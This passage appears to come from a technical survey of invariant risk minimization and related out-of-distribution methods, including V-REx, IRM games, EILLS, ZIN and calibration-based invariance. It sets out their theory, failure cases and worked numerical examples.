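Rosenfeld and colleagues study classification in a model that keeps stable and unstable features apart:

y = 1 with probability η, otherwise −1

z_c ~ Normal(y · μ_c, σ_c² I)

z_e ~ Normal(y · μ_e, σ_e² I)

x = f(z_c, z_e)

The d_c stable features z_c relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The mean and variance of the d_e environment-dependent features z_e change between environments. The function f that produces the input loses no information and is the same in every environment. The analysis assumes unlimited data from E environments, so sampling noise cannot cause any failure.

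If f is linear and E is larger than d_e, no linear representation that uses z_e satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier, apart from degenerate cases. If f is linear but E is at most d_e, and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses z_e does satisfy the constraint. It has a lower training risk than the best predictor from z_c alone, so IRM selects it instead.

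The best weight for predicting a label from a Gaussian feature is twice the feature's mean divided by its variance. A weighted sum p · z_e, with p of length 1, has mean p · μ_e and variance σ_e², so its best weight is 2(p · μ_e) / σ_e². Requiring this weight to be the same in every environment gives one equation per environment, and a suitable p can satisfy them all if there are at least as many features as environments.

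Suppose two unstable features each have variance 1, with means (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Their sum has mean 3 in both, so it appears stable. With equally common labels, a classifier that uses only the sum is right 98% of the time in training, compared with 84% for one that uses a stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1. In a new environment with means (−2, −1), the first classifier is right 2% of the time and the second is still right 84% of the time. Adding a training environment with means (1, 3) would show that the sum is unstable, and no other nonzero weighting of the two features would have the same mean in all three.

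The example also illustrates another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues. If E is at most d_e and the unstable features are predictive enough, a predictor that uses only those features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the best stable predictor. In their toy calculations, such a predictor usually existed until the number of environments reached roughly d_e − d_c.

When the inputs are images, this count is lower than that of Arjovsky and colleagues because it grows with the number of unstable features, not the number of pixels, but it is still high. Ten camera-trap sites would be enough for at most nine unstable dimensions, and scenery, lighting and camera position probably vary in more ways than that. In Colored MNIST, colour is the only unstable feature, which may be why two environments were enough.

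### A predictor that only looks invariant

If f is non-linear and Φ can be any function, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the number of training environments is no longer a useful guide to whether training will produce an invariant predictor. They construct a predictor that is almost perfectly invariant across the training environments but behaves like ERM in other environments.

Suppose there are d_e unstable features, each with variance 1. When d_e is large, nearly all cases from an environment lie about √d_e from the mean for their label. The construction draws a slightly larger ball around each of these means. For a case inside any ball, Φ returns only the stable features. For a case outside all of them, it returns every feature, and the classifier applies the weights that ERM would use. With 100 unstable features and balls whose radius is √2 times the typical distance, at most about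 4 training cases in a million fall outside. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is close to zero.

In a new environment whose means lie well outside the balls, almost every case falls in the region where the predictor acts like ERM. If the unstable features' relationship with the label is also reversed there, and these features outweigh the stable ones, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of cases, apart from a small correction.

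The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that such a predictor will often achieve a better value of the objective, since using every feature lowers the risk on the few cases outside the balls. But a neural network trained by gradient descent need not learn a function that changes exactly where the training data end. The construction also needs new inputs that differ from the training inputs, and Kamath and colleagues point out that it relies on environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST, every digit and both colours occur in training, so there is no region outside the training data for the construction to use. IRMv1 did much better than ERM there when the colours were reversed.

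Other methods face the same difficulty as IRM. The constructed predictor and the ideal one agree on practically all training inputs, so no method could distinguish them by training results alone. Any method that selects the ideal one must rely on something else, such as a preference for simpler functions.

### Families of environments

Kamath and colleagues ask how environments must be related for an invariance that holds in some of them to hold in all of them. They describe a family of environments by a parameter θ, such as the share of images in which the background matches the label, and let the developer sample some values of θ.

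Even if the distribution changes continuously with θ, infinitely many training environments can fail to reveal that a feature is unstable. Suppose θ runs from 0 to 1, and the background matches the label in 80% of cases for θ up to ¼, then less and less often as θ increases. A developer who sampled every environment below ¼ would find the same 80% match in all of them.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the family of environments is analytic and there are finitely many possible inputs and outcomes, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariances of the original IRM constraint. A function is analytic if a power series describes it around every point, and its values on any small interval then determine it everywhere. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways. For each grouping, the difference in average outcomes between environments is an analytic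 function, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only in exceptional cases. Two environments picked at random will therefore almost surely avoid the exceptions for every grouping.

The argument fails for the scalar condition that underlies the IRMv1 penalty, because infinitely many predictors could satisfy that condition and each may have its own exceptions. The proof for the scalar condition needs a continuum of training environments, as does the extension of the original result to infinitely many inputs. Even in the favourable case, analyticity guarantees little in practice. An analytic family can come arbitrarily close to the example with the background, so the difference between two training environments may be real but far too small to detect.

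Finding every invariance may also not be enough, because there can be more than one. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, each taking the values −1, 0 and 1, and a label of −1 or 1. The average label is 0.3 times X₁ given X₁, and 0.3 times X₂ given X₂, in every environment. Predicting from either input alone is therefore invariant, but combining them is not. X₁ always takes its three values equally often. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3. With half the squared error as the loss, the two predictors have risks

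risk from X₁ = 0.47

risk from X₂ = 0.47 + 0.09 · θ

If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0 and predicts nothing, so its risk rises to 0.50, the same as always predicting zero. X₂ is like a medical test whose result means the same thing at every hospital but which some hospitals rarely order. Requiring Φ(X) and Y to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select X₁, but would leave no usable predictor in problems where the share of positive cases changes.

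### How much data IRM needs

The results so far assume unlimited data from each environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many samples ERM and IRM need. The target is the predictor E[Y | Φ*(X)], where Φ* is a representation with a stable relation to the outcome. The paper proves that this predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error if the variance of Y given Φ*(X) is the same everywhere and if, in at least one possible environment, the rest of X adds no information about Y. The constant variance gives the predictor the same risk in every environment. In the environment where the rest of X adds nothing, no other predictor has a lower risk, so none can have a lower worst-case risk.

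Under covariate shift, Φ* keeps all of X, and both methods converge to E[Y | X]. For a choice among H candidate predictors, the sufficient numbers of samples are

ERM: (8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ)

IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) · log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

L and L′ are bounds on the loss and on its derivative in the IRM penalty, ν is the excess risk allowed, ε is the penalty allowed, and δ is the probability of failure. The second IRM term does not depend on H, so when H is large the first term determines how many samples IRM needs. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, IRM needs only 4% more samples than ERM. Neither method is clearly better, and there is no reason to prefer IRM.

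If there is a hidden confounder, or if the inputs include effects of the outcome, ERM converges to the wrong predictor however much data it has. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within √ε of the ideal weights with (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ) samples. The proof needs a stronger version of general position. It also needs a class of candidates that excludes predictors close to zero, because the zero predictor always satisfies the scalar condition. The number of environments required is also a serious limit, because it grows like nᵖ for a polynomial of degree p in n inputs. With 20 inputs and degree 3, it is already in the thousands.

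They tested the distinction on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In the covariate shift version, the label is always the true digit class, and colour correlates with it only because of how the researchers selected the images. In the others, the label produces the colour (the original design), a shared noise variable links the two, or both mechanisms operate. IRM and ERM did about equally well under covariate shift, and IRM did better in the other three versions at every sample size. In the shared noise version, however, IRM got 45% of test images wrong, which is much better than ERM's 70% but hardly better than guessing.

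These bounds count all samples together. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how many each environment must supply, and derives a requirement of the form

samples per environment ≥ a/E + b

where a and b depend on the accuracy wanted and on the complexity of the predictors. More environments would reduce the first term, but no number of them would remove the minimum b.

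However, the proof wrongly assumes that one predictor fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of separate predictors fitted to each environment, when the reverse is true. Two environments with the same inputs and opposite labels are a counterexample, since each has a perfect classifier but no single classifier is accurate in both, however much data is available. The bound can hold only if one classifier is best in all the training environments, but Zheng presents not making that assumption as an advantage.

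For unseen environments, Zheng adds a term for the distance between the source and target distributions, which training cannot reduce. The same term appears in a companion paper on regularised training with few samples, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026). In that paper, the term exceeds the largest possible loss once the average distance passes 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.83. Without an invariance assumption, this kind of guarantee covers only targets that resemble the sources.

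### When nobody recorded the environments

Many datasets arrive as a single pool, with no record of where each case came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to recover useful environments from the pool itself. Their method has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary ERM model as a reference. Give every training case a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model violates the invariance condition as much as possible.
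2. Run IRM, or another method that uses environments, on the two environments found.

In the two-clue problem with shape and background, suppose the reference model relies on the background. The most damaging split puts the cases where the background gives the right label in one environment and the rest in the other. The background is then right 100% of the time in one and 0% in the other, a much sharper contrast than the original 90% and 80%. Shape is still right 75% of the time in both, because the two clues err independently, so IRM selects shape. That sharper contrast may explain why inferred environments can be better than recorded ones. In a synthetic regression, Creager and colleagues got more accurate results from IRM with inferred environments than with hand-built ones.

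The first stage can also do harm if the reference model relies on shape. The same procedure then separates the cases where shape is right from those where it is wrong, which makes the background look stable. In a follow-up experiment, Creager and colleagues found that the method discovers useful environments only when the reference model relies on the spurious feature. Creager later noted in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) that the approach works with any training objective that uses environments. Changing the objective in the second stage would not remove the dependence on the reference model, because that dependence comes from the first stage.

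Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can avoid this kind of dependence if it has only inputs and outcomes. They give two processes, each with two equally large environments:

| | Clue 1 is right | Clue 2 is right | Stable clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% | Clue 1 |
| Process A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% | Clue 1 |
| Process B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% | Clue 2 |
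| Process B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% | Clue 2 |

Once pooled, the two processes produce the same distribution of data. In both, one clue is right 75% of the time and the other 85%, and their errors are independent given the label. An algorithm given only the pooled data must return the same predictor in both cases, so it relies on an unstable clue in at least one of them. With environment labels, IRM finds the stable clue in each. Lin and colleagues prove that for every pooled distribution from a process of this kind, another process gives the same distribution but has different stable features.

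They confirmed the point with images. Process A is Colored MNIST, where the digit's shape is the stable clue. Process B is a variant they built in which colour is stable and shape is not. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after the unstable clue has reversed.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
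| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the stable clue alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Environment inference matched IRM on the first dataset because ERM relies on colour there, as the method requires. On the second dataset, ERM again relies mainly on colour, and the method discarded the feature it should have kept.

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, needs additional information Z about each case, such as the time or place of recording. It uses Z alone to divide the cases into environments, and learns the division that makes the gap in loss between a shared classifier and separate classifiers for each environment largest. At the same time, it trains a representation that keeps this gap small.

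Lin and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this identifies the stable features if and only if Z satisfies two conditions. First, Z must add no information about the outcome once the stable features are known. Second, for every unstable feature, some division based on Z must reveal that it is unstable. Creager and colleagues' method violates the first condition because it gives each case its own probability of belonging to each environment, and can therefore sort cases by their outcomes. In the extreme, one environment would contain all the positive cases and the other all the negative ones, and no useful feature would be invariant.

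Results on real data fit these conditions. In classifying land cover from satellite measurements, with Africa as the target, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, against 58.3% for ERM. Climate is a less suitable Z because it helps to predict vegetation directly. On photographs of faces, where smiling correlated with gender in training, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment rose from 47.6% with one annotated attribute as Z to 67.3% with seven. IRM, which used the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

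### Discovered and synthetic environments

More recent proposals also do without recorded environments, each relying on a different assumption instead. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) describe a paradox: identifying spurious correlations requires environments, but defining good environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. Their method creates environments by transforming the training data, for instance by rotating images or changing how strongly colour correlates with the label. It learns how often to use each transformation while training the predictor, and works with IRM and several other objectives.

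The missing knowledge comes from the choice of transformations. Someone who includes recolouring assumes that colour should not affect the label, which would be a mistake in Lin and colleagues' second dataset. The guarantee also depends on this choice, because it covers a target only if the target is a mixture of the chosen transformations. If the target mixture has a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of ρ from the learned one, the bound on the loss increases by √(ρ/2). For a loss between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 adds 0.1, and a divergence of 2 adds 1, so the bound no longer rules out any possible loss.

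In environment inference, Creager and colleagues search for the environments in which the reference model does worst, whereas Matymov and colleagues adjust the mixture of transformations to reduce the training objective. This adjustment alone would favour easy transformations. A penalty for moving away from a preset mixture counteracts this, so the preset mixture is also part of the assumption.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, use a single dataset and no transformations. They assume that the outcome is a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of that function's value:

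Y = g₀(X) + ε

The squared error of the causal predictor g₀ is then the same on average at every predicted value. Reweighting the data according to a predictor's own output, for example to make high predictions more common, creates a synthetic environment. The risk of g₀ is the same in all such environments, while the risk of a predictor that is more accurate at some predicted values than at others varies. To measure this variation, Yang and colleagues compare the overall average squared error with the average among cases whose predictions fall below a threshold, and combine the results over all thresholds into a penalty.

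The assumption about noise excludes yes-or-no outcomes such as hospital readmission, because their variance depends on their probability. Predictors other than g₀ can also have a constant squared error, so Yang and colleagues also assume that the output of every such predictor is uncorrelated with ε. They note that this second assumption fails whenever inputs and outcome are jointly Gaussian and least squares differs from g₀. The errors of least squares are then independent of the inputs, so least squares has a constant squared error, and it also has the lowest risk.

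In the three-variable example, IRM trained on only one environment would return the least-squares weights, which fall mostly on the effect. A second environment allows IRM to rule out those weights.

Reweighting by the prediction also leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, so the synthetic environments are all covariate shifts. Yang and colleagues prove robustness to shifts of this type for a finite penalty, and state that the guarantee does not cover changes in P(Y | X). When real environments are available, they apply their penalty within each one and combine it with a method that penalises differences in risk between environments. On data from experiments that switch off individual genes, this combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

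## Other training objectives based on invariance

IRM requires the average outcome given Φ(X) to be the same in every environment, and IRMv1 enforces a weak version of this by penalising a squared derivative. Later objectives either hold a different quantity constant or enforce the same condition by other means. CLOvE, for example, penalises miscalibration in each environment. *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) drops the outcome and requires only that P(Φ(X)) be constant across environments. This condition ruled out X₁ in the earlier three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂.

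### Equal risks

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, hold the risk itself constant. Their main objective, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks across the m training environments:

V-REx: minimise Σ Rᵉ(f) + β · Var( R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f) )

At β = 0 this is ERM with equal weight on every environment, and as β grows the risks are forced to be equal. A second version, MM-REx, explains the word "extrapolation":

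MM-REx: minimise the largest value of Σ λₑ Rᵉ(f), over weights λₑ that sum to 1 and are at least λ_min

With λ_min = 0, the MM-REx objective is the risk in the worst training environment. With two environments and λ_min = −1, it is twice the larger risk minus the smaller. In the two-clue problem, predicting from the background has errors of 10% and 20%, so the objective is 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, the error it would have in an environment where the background is right 70% of the time. Predicting from shape gives 25%, so minimising this objective selects shape, whereas minimising the risk in the worst training environment selects the background.

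Equal risks are a stronger demand on an invariant predictor than equal E[Y | Φ(X)]. Under squared loss, the risk of the predictor E[Y | Φ(X)] is the average variance of Y given Φ(X), so this variance has to be constant as well. In the three-variable example, the predictor a · X₁ + b · X₂ has risk

σ² · [ (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² ] + b²

This risk is the same at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket is zero, which means a = 0 and b = 1. With a large β, V-REx therefore predicts Y with X₂, the effect of Y, whose risk is 1 in both environments, rather than with X₁, whose risks are 10 and 20. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in the synthetic regressions of the IRM paper, where V-REx did poorly and IRM did well when the noise in Y differed between environments.

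Requiring equal risks can rule out the best predictor even under covariate shift. At the two invented hospitals, the best predictor has a squared error of 0.09 on younger patients and 0.21 on older ones. Its risk is 0.114 at hospital A and 0.162 at hospital B, only because B has more older patients. To equalise the risks, a predictor has to do as badly on younger patients as on older ones. It does this with the least added error by predicting 0.45 for younger patients, of whom 10% return.

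The theory behind V-REx assumes that the lowest achievable loss is the same for every input. Then, in a linear Gaussian model with all causes recorded, a predictor whose risk is equal under three different interventions on each input must have the causal coefficients. If a predictor gives an input the wrong weight, its risk when that input is fixed at x is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points, so the risks under three different interventions cannot all be equal.

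V-REx also handles some shifts that IRM does not. Suppose a hidden variable U with variance 1 influences both input and outcome:

X ← U + noise with variance δ

Y ← X + U

If all variables are Gaussian and δ is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, the regression of Y on X has slope 1.5 in the first and 1.25 in the second, so no non-zero multiple of X is invariant in IRM's sense. The risk of b · X is (1 − b)²(1 + δ) + 2(1 − b) + 1, which is equal in both environments only at b = 1, the causal coefficient. This is also the only value of b for which the risk stays bounded as δ grows.

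Requiring equal risks across environments can also protect a model that is too simple for its task. Suppose a predictor must return the same number for two groups, and the outcome is always 0 in the first group and always 1 in the second. The second group makes up 10% of one training environment and 20% of the other. ERM returns 0.15, which gives a squared error of 0.72 in a population containing only the second group. Requiring equal risks gives a prediction of 0.5, whose squared error is 0.25 for any mix of the two groups.

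V-REx did better than IRM in versions of Colored MNIST that also changed the mix of labels, digits or shades, but its advantage was fragile. In a random search over 340 settings at uneven mixes, V-REx beat guessing in only 2% to 24% of the settings, and IRM never did.

### A game between environments

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep IRM's condition but replace the penalty. Each environment has its own classifier wᵉ, and the predictor uses the average of all m classifiers. Training takes the environments in turn and adjusts only that environment's classifier:

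wᵉ minimises Rᵉ( (1/m) · (w¹ + … + wᵐ) ∘ Φ ), with the other classifiers fixed

The process is at a Nash equilibrium when changing any one environment's classifier alone cannot lower that environment's risk. The average classifier is then invariant. If some other classifier w′ were better in environment e, changing wᵉ to m · w′ minus the sum of the other classifiers would make the average exactly w′ and lower the risk in e. The converse also holds, so the equilibria and the invariant predictors coincide. The proof requires only that the class of classifiers contain all sums and multiples of its members. The game therefore tolerates the same shifts as IRM, but it allows nonlinear classifiers and needs no penalty strength λ.

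An equilibrium may not exist for a given Φ. Suppose Φ keeps only the colour in Colored MNIST, which predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The best logits for the two environments are 2.20 and 1.39. If the second classifier starts at 0, the first moves to 4.39 to bring the average to 2.20. The second then moves to −1.62 to bring the average to 1.39, and the first moves to 6.02 to bring it back to 2.20. The two classifiers keep moving further apart, while their average alternates between 2.20 and 1.39.

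Similarly, in experiments on coloured pictures of clothing, the accuracy of one variant swung between about 88%, when the predictor relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly did. In this variant, Φ passes the image through unchanged, so it cannot discard colour. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the phase when the predictor hardly used colour, using an accuracy threshold that they chose by looking at a plot of the accuracy. The game reached similar test accuracy to IRMv1 with less variation between runs, but these results depend on the stopping rule, because training did not settle at an equilibrium.

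### When the unstable feature adds nothing

In the cow example, the background adds no information about the label once the animal's shape is known. E[Y | X] is therefore the same in every environment, and a representation that keeps both shape and background meets the IRM constraint however many environments are used. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such stable features fully informative. In Colored MNIST, label noise makes shape only partially informative, so colour adds information about the label, and IRM can detect that this information changes between environments.

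The extra feature can cause errors when it takes values that training did not cover. Suppose x₁ is 0 or 1, Y equals x₁, and x₂ is also 0 or 1 and agrees with x₁ in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. The rule "predict 1 if x₁ + 0.5 · x₂ is above 0.75" makes no mistakes in either environment, or in any new one where x₂ is still 0 or 1, however the correlation changes. But if x₂ is 2 and x₁ is 0, the rule wrongly predicts 1.

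If the stable features can also take new values, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. Training data with a gap between the two classes leave room for many boundaries, and new cases may fall between them. Linear regression does not have this problem, because its numerical outcomes determine the coefficients. The 2021 paper therefore assumes that the stable features keep their range, and lets the unstable ones leave theirs. Among the accurate invariant predictors, it picks the one whose output has the lowest entropy h, a measure of how much information the output carries:

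minimise Σ hᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to an average risk of at most r and a w that is best in every environment

In the example, x₁ alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and x₁ and x₂ together have 1.47 bits when they agree 90% of the time. The theorem assumes that, in training, the unstable features are a linear function of the stable ones plus independent noise. Any weight on the unstable features then adds noise to the output and raises its entropy. In practice, the method adds γ · Var(Φ(X)) to the IRMv1 objective, since a larger variance allows a larger entropy.

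Low entropy cannot replace invariance as a criterion for choosing features. Suppose Y is 1 when two stable bits differ, except that noise flips Y in 25% of cases. A single unstable bit matches Y in 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the environment. The unstable bit is simpler and more accurate than the stable pair, so only the invariance condition excludes it.

The two penalties can be hard to combine. On a synthetic task with fully informative features and six environments, the entropy penalty alone gave 2% errors, but adding the invariance penalty raised this to 43%. In the two-feature example, ERM also discards x₂ if training runs long enough, so part of the entropy penalty's benefit is speed. In one calculation, by the time the entropy penalty had reduced the weight on x₂ to a thousandth of the weight on x₁, the ratio under ERM was still at least 0.09.

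### Least squares with an invariance penalty

If the inputs are recorded variables and not pixels, one can search for a subset of them and prove more about the result. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, assume that some set of inputs has the same linear relation to the average outcome in every environment. Their objective, EILLS, is

minimise Σ Rᵉ(β) + γ · Σⱼ 1[βⱼ ≠ 0] · Σₑ ( Eᵉ[ (Y − β · X) Xⱼ ] )²

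The indicator 1[βⱼ ≠ 0] restricts the penalty to inputs that the predictor uses. The penalty is zero only if the same coefficients are the least-squares solution for those inputs in every environment. IRMv1 is weaker because it only requires the errors to be uncorrelated with the prediction, whereas EILLS requires them to be uncorrelated with each input the predictor uses.

Unlike V-REx, EILLS tolerates changes in the noise of Y. In the three-variable example, EILLS returns exactly X₁, with no weight on X₂, once γ exceeds about 160. IRMv1 does not achieve this at any finite λ.

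Given enough data and a large enough γ, the method finds the right coefficients if the environments differ in a way that reveals every spurious input. This requires that whenever any input in a set correlates with the noise in Y on average across environments, the least-squares coefficients for that set differ between at least two environments. Two environments can be enough, however many inputs there are. The resulting predictor also has the lowest worst-case squared error over all distributions with bounded variances and the same average of Y given the chosen inputs. The guarantee does not cover anticausal problems or hidden variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome.

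EILLS checks only linear relations, so errors at different input values can still cancel. Adversarial invariance learning, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes this restriction with a penalty of the form

Σₑ max over g of Eᵉ[ (Y − f(X)) · g(X_S) − ½ g(X_S)² ]

Here S is the set of inputs that f uses, and a second neural network searches for the function g. The maximum is at g = Eᵉ[Y − f(X) | X_S], the average error given those inputs, and the maximum value is half the average square of this g. The penalty is therefore zero only if f equals the conditional expectation of Y given X_S in every environment. According to *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, gradient methods do well on this objective in practice, but there is no proof that they find its minimum.

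### Why the search is hard

The indicator in EILLS makes the computation slow. According to *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025), an exact solution requires a separate optimisation for each of the 2ᵖ subsets of p inputs. With 25 inputs, that is about 34 million optimisations.

Testing inputs for stability one at a time does not work, because each input's coefficient depends on which other inputs are in the regression. Suppose Y is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.2 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1.2 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, and the same is true of X₂. Each input therefore looks unstable by itself, but regressing Y on both gives each a coefficient of 1 in both environments.

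The proof of the NP-hardness result mentioned earlier starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-term clauses. From any such formula, the proof constructs two environments that have a non-trivial invariant set exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast general algorithm for detecting non-trivial invariant sets would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

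The problem is hard even when the algorithm receives the exact covariances, so sampling noise is not the cause. It stays hard when the environments satisfy the identification condition of EILLS, when each input correlates with only a few others, and when every non-invariant set varies clearly between environments. Accepting an approximate solution does not help, because no fast method for invariant prediction can guarantee a reasonable error in every case. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant inputs, by contrast, fast methods predict well even when they select some wrong variables. These are worst-case results, so fast methods could still work under stronger assumptions about the data.

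### What the faster methods assume

*Fundamental Computational Limits* proposes such a method itself. It adds a penalty to pooled least squares:

minimise (1/m) · Σ Rᵉ(β) + γ · Σⱼ wₖ(j) · |βⱼ|

The weight wₖ(j) limits how much predictions can vary across environments when input j is included, and k sets how much computation goes into finding it. A small k identifies the causal coefficients only if the inputs have a suitable low-dimensional structure, which the user cannot check beforehand. Raising k to the number of inputs removes this assumption but makes the computation exponential again.

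A moderate γ keeps some weight on unstable inputs. This helps if, for example, most cows in the target also stand on grass, because ignoring the background would then reduce accuracy. With a moderate γ, the method guarantees robustness to a limited set of shifts, with more protection in the directions that varied in training.

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts how environments may differ. Its method, NegDRO, minimises the worst weighted sum of risks and, like MM-REx, allows negative weights. It assumes one linear causal model for all variables, in which each environment only adds its own random disturbances to the inputs. The example with the hidden variable U fits this model, and NegDRO allows hidden variables. Under a further condition on how the disturbances vary, gradient descent can stop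 only at the causal solution, so NegDRO does not need to search subsets. Two environments can again be enough. In the paper's tests, both EILLS and the subset-testing procedure of Peters and colleagues took more than half an hour with 25 inputs.

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, do not restrict the interventions on the inputs. They require both the least-squares coefficients and the risks to be constant across environments. Requiring constant risks can separate causes from effects when the coefficients alone cannot. Suppose Y is X₁ plus independent noise, each with variance 0.5. Suppose also that X₂ is 0.5 · Y plus independent noise of variance 1 in one environment, and 2 · Y plus the same noise in the other. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments, but the risk is 0.8 in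 the first and 0.2 in the second, whereas regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 and a risk of 0.5 in both.

| Input used | Coefficient, environment 1 | Coefficient, environment 2 | Risk, environment 1 | Risk, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (cause) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ (effect) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

EILLS cannot distinguish between the two inputs, since both have constant coefficients and the same total risk. Requiring equal risks across environments excludes X₂, but this assumes that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment. In the earlier three-variable example, the noise distribution varies, and no set of inputs meets this requirement.

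Zhang and colleagues search the subsets with a branch-and-bound algorithm, which discards a family of subsets after proving that none of them beats the best one found so far. If it stops early, it returns a bound on how far its answer is from the optimum. The search can still take exponential time on difficult data, which is consistent with the hardness result. They also give a test that identifies a single input as a cause if every set without it is clearly non-invariant. Like the procedure of Peters and colleagues, this test limits the rate of false discoveries even when the environments are too similar to identify all the causes.

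### Absolute penalties and mixed shifts

Lai and Wang proposed in 2024 to read IRM as a total-variation problem. Total variation measures how much a function changes, and image processing uses it to remove noise. In practice, this reading replaces the squared derivative in IRMv1 with its absolute value:

minimise Σ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · | d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1 | }

With this change, a small spurious weight b on X₂ in the three-variable example adds a penalty proportional to b² instead of b⁴. At large λ, increasing λ 1,000-fold therefore shrinks b about 1,000-fold instead of 10-fold, though b is still never exactly zero.

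*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines this penalty with a second network that gives more weight to rare, difficult cases within each environment. A further penalty stops the network from concentrating the weight on too few cases. Both the risk and the derivative use the new weights, which can expose errors that IRMv1 misses because they cancel in an ordinary average. In the hardest simulation, accuracy in the worst group was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% when only the risk used the weights. The theorems establish that a solution exists and that the weighted risks stay bounded, but they do not guarantee accuracy in new environments.

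The second-order penalties that can remove a spurious feature completely may remove a stable one first. Wang, He and Cui derive the threshold for a model with one feature. Let a be the average product of feature and outcome, γ the feature's sensitivity to the environment, and μ the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all weights. The feature disappears when the penalty strength reaches

(a²/μ − μ) / γ

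With μ = 0.1, a spurious feature with a = 0.9 and sensitivity γ = 1 disappears at a penalty strength of 8. A stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 disappears at 12, so any strength between 8 and 12 keeps only the stable feature. If the stable feature's sensitivity were 0.4, it would disappear at 6, before the spurious one. This can happen when the penalty compares feature distributions, as some second-order penalties do, because a stable feature's distribution may change even if its relation to the outcome does not. Without further causal assumptions, one generally cannot determine from finitely many training environments which sensitivities would suppress exactly the spurious features.

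## Calibration in every environment as a test of invariance

Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill, but 85% of such patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) treats this as a reason to suspect that the classifier uses a spurious correlation, because the features that led it to predict 90% indicate a different risk at each hospital. Checking every prediction level in this way is a stricter test than the one in IRMv1, and the two can give different results even with only two binary inputs.

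### One condition per environment, or one per prediction

Write f for the whole predictor. For squared loss, IRMv1 sets a single condition in each environment e:

Eᵉ[ (f(X) − Y) · f(X) ] = 0

Calibration in environment e requires

Eᵉ[ Y − f(X) | f(X) = v ] = 0, for every value v that f takes there

Multiplying the calibration condition at each v by v and averaging over all cases gives the IRMv1 equation, so every calibrated predictor satisfies it. The reverse is false, because errors at different values of v can cancel in the average. Calibration requires the average of (Y − f(X)) · g(f(X)) to be zero for every function g, whereas IRMv1 requires this only for g(v) = v. Calibration in every environment is also a form of multicalibration, with one grouping function marking each environment.

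### The two-bit problem

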